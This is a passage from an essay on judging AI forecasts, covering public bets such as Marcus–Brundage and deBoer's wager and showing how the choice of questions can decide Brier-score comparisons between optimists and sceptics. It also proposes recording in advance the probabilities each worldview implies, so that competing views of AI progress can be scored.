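Marcus's record looks better when compared with bolder forecasts. Early in 2025 Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said that agents were about to start a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* reports that this did not happen. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent once spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. Marcus was far more accurate than Benioff and Musk, and someone who knew only their forecasts would conclude that the sceptics had been right about 2025.

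For 2026, Marcus predicted no AGI, home robots that would be mostly demonstrations, and a growing backlash against AI. He also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the peak bubble, but added that valuations might rise before they fell. Because of that caveat, no valuation in 2026 could have proved him wrong, though Anthropic's sale of shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion that October looks bad for the prediction.

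### Public bets

Two people who make a bet have to agree in advance on how to score it. In December 2024 Marcus made one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. Ordinary adults can do four of them, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Two need an expert: writing a legal brief without invented cases and producing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. The other four are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

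If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Gary Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Miles Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage should accept these terms only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. The odds are much weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, since even someone who gave AI an 85% chance would have reason to take his side. In an early copy of the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

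Even if AI does all six of the easier tasks, Brundage needs two of the hardest four. Translating proofs looks within reach because AI systems have already written many results in Lean, although the test requires success on all 20 papers. He would then need a prize-winning book, a screenplay or a great discovery. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might qualify as the discovery, but the bet requires "little or no human involvement", and a human shared the credit for the proof reported in November. A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide, so the outcome may depend on how they interpret that requirement.

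People who agree about the speed of progress can also bet against each other. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt put the chance of a crash at about 25% and Marcus (a different Marcus) put it at about 4%, though both expected slower progress than *AI 2027*. One of their signs of a crash was annual revenue at Anthropic below $400 million, and in 2025 Anthropic took in more than ten times that. If no crash comes, Remmelt will lose the bet without having been shown to be a bad forecaster, because Marcus's forecast made that outcome only 1.28 times as likely as Remmelt's did (0.96/0.75).

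In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer challenged Scott Alexander to a bet on AI's effects over three years. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer wrote that he takes claims about AI seriously only when somebody can show him the effects now. He wins only if the economy stays within certain limits. For example, the richest 1% must receive less than 35% of income, and median household income must not fall by more than 40% relative to the mean. In *zeshen's shortform*, zeshen sided with deBoer on nearly all the terms but expected models to beat benchmarks faster than even the most optimistic people predict. So a win for deBoer would not necessarily show that AI had progressed slowly.

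### Does the choice of questions decide the winner?

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for giving their honest probability on each question, but it can't make the set of questions fair. Suppose one forecaster, Faye, expects fast progress. She gives an 80% chance to each of several high benchmark scores and a 60% chance to each of several claims that agents will do some job dependably. Another forecaster, Sam, gives them 40% and 15%. All the high scores happen, and none of the claims about agents come true.

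| Questions asked | Faye's Brier score | Sam's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 on benchmarks, 2 on reliability | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 5 of each | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 on benchmarks, 8 on reliability | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The choice of questions can determine which of two honest forecasters scores better. This matters because benchmark questions are the easiest to write. They come with a number and a date, whereas a question about reliable agents requires someone to define "reliable" and then test it.

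The real record partly fits this pattern. Cautious forecasters have mostly been wrong about benchmarks, both in the 2022 tournament and on the expert panel, but mostly right about whether AI can do dependable work. Researchers at Berkeley built a test from working professionals' assignments to check the claim that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, agents completed about one task in four.

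Two results don't fit this pattern. First, the most optimistic forecasters overestimated progress even on some benchmarks. *AI 2027* did so on SWE-bench, and Cotra did so on nearly all the benchmarks. Second, revenue, which measures use in the real world, grew faster than almost anyone had forecast. Sceptics can say that revenue measures what customers spend, not what they gain, but those who expected customers to lose interest were wrong. Who has been right therefore depends on whose forecasts we compare as well as on the type of question. Fast-progress forecasters have done better than generalists on benchmarks, and sceptics have done better than company executives on agents.

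Both sides could reduce the problem by writing equal numbers of questions and keeping only those where their probabilities clearly differ. Reporting separate scores for level, rate and effect would also help. If Narayanan and Kapoor then scored well on effect, no one would take that as a judgment on how fast models improve.

### Judging whole worldviews

Narayanan thinks that questions with exact answers are too narrow to settle his disagreement with Cotra. His claim that the outside world limits the speed of AI development is too broad for a forecasting site like Metaculus, but he thinks people can still test it. In their dialogue, he proposed that each side describe its worldview and list many indicators and predictions that follow from it. People would then gather the data and judge which worldview fits it better.

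The proposal addresses a weakness in the forecasts above, since Narayanan could not have learned from any benchmark question whether skill carries over from simulations to weddings. But it shares a problem with Marcus's predictions for 2024, which one person scored at 7 and another at 3.25. When scoring relies on loose judgement, each side can count the same events as a success, and by the summer of 2026 both had done so. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan called his framework correct and useful unless some future break occurs, such as one caused by self-improving AI. Kokotajlo thought that things were roughly on track for *AI 2027*, only slower.

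Both claims may be true. The critic on Second Thoughts thinks the two views predict nearly the same things before strong AGI. Lifland objected that evidence favoring one view will appear earlier, but he worries that it won't change people's minds because none of it will be conclusive. Some parts of a worldview may also be impossible to test. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that the team can strictly grade predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but no one can disprove a claim that a model shares human goals until something goes badly wrong.

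The two methods can be combined if each side records beforehand the probability its worldview implies for every indicator. Suppose the fast view implies a 60% chance that a general assistant will book travel dependably by the end of 2028, and the normal-technology view implies 15%. If such an assistant appears by then, the evidence favours the fast view by 4 to 1. If not, it favours the normal-technology view by 85 to 40, or about 2 to 1. Judges would still have to decide what "dependably" means and how much the indicators overlap, to avoid counting one surprise several times. But with the probabilities on record, neither side could later claim to have expected the result all along.
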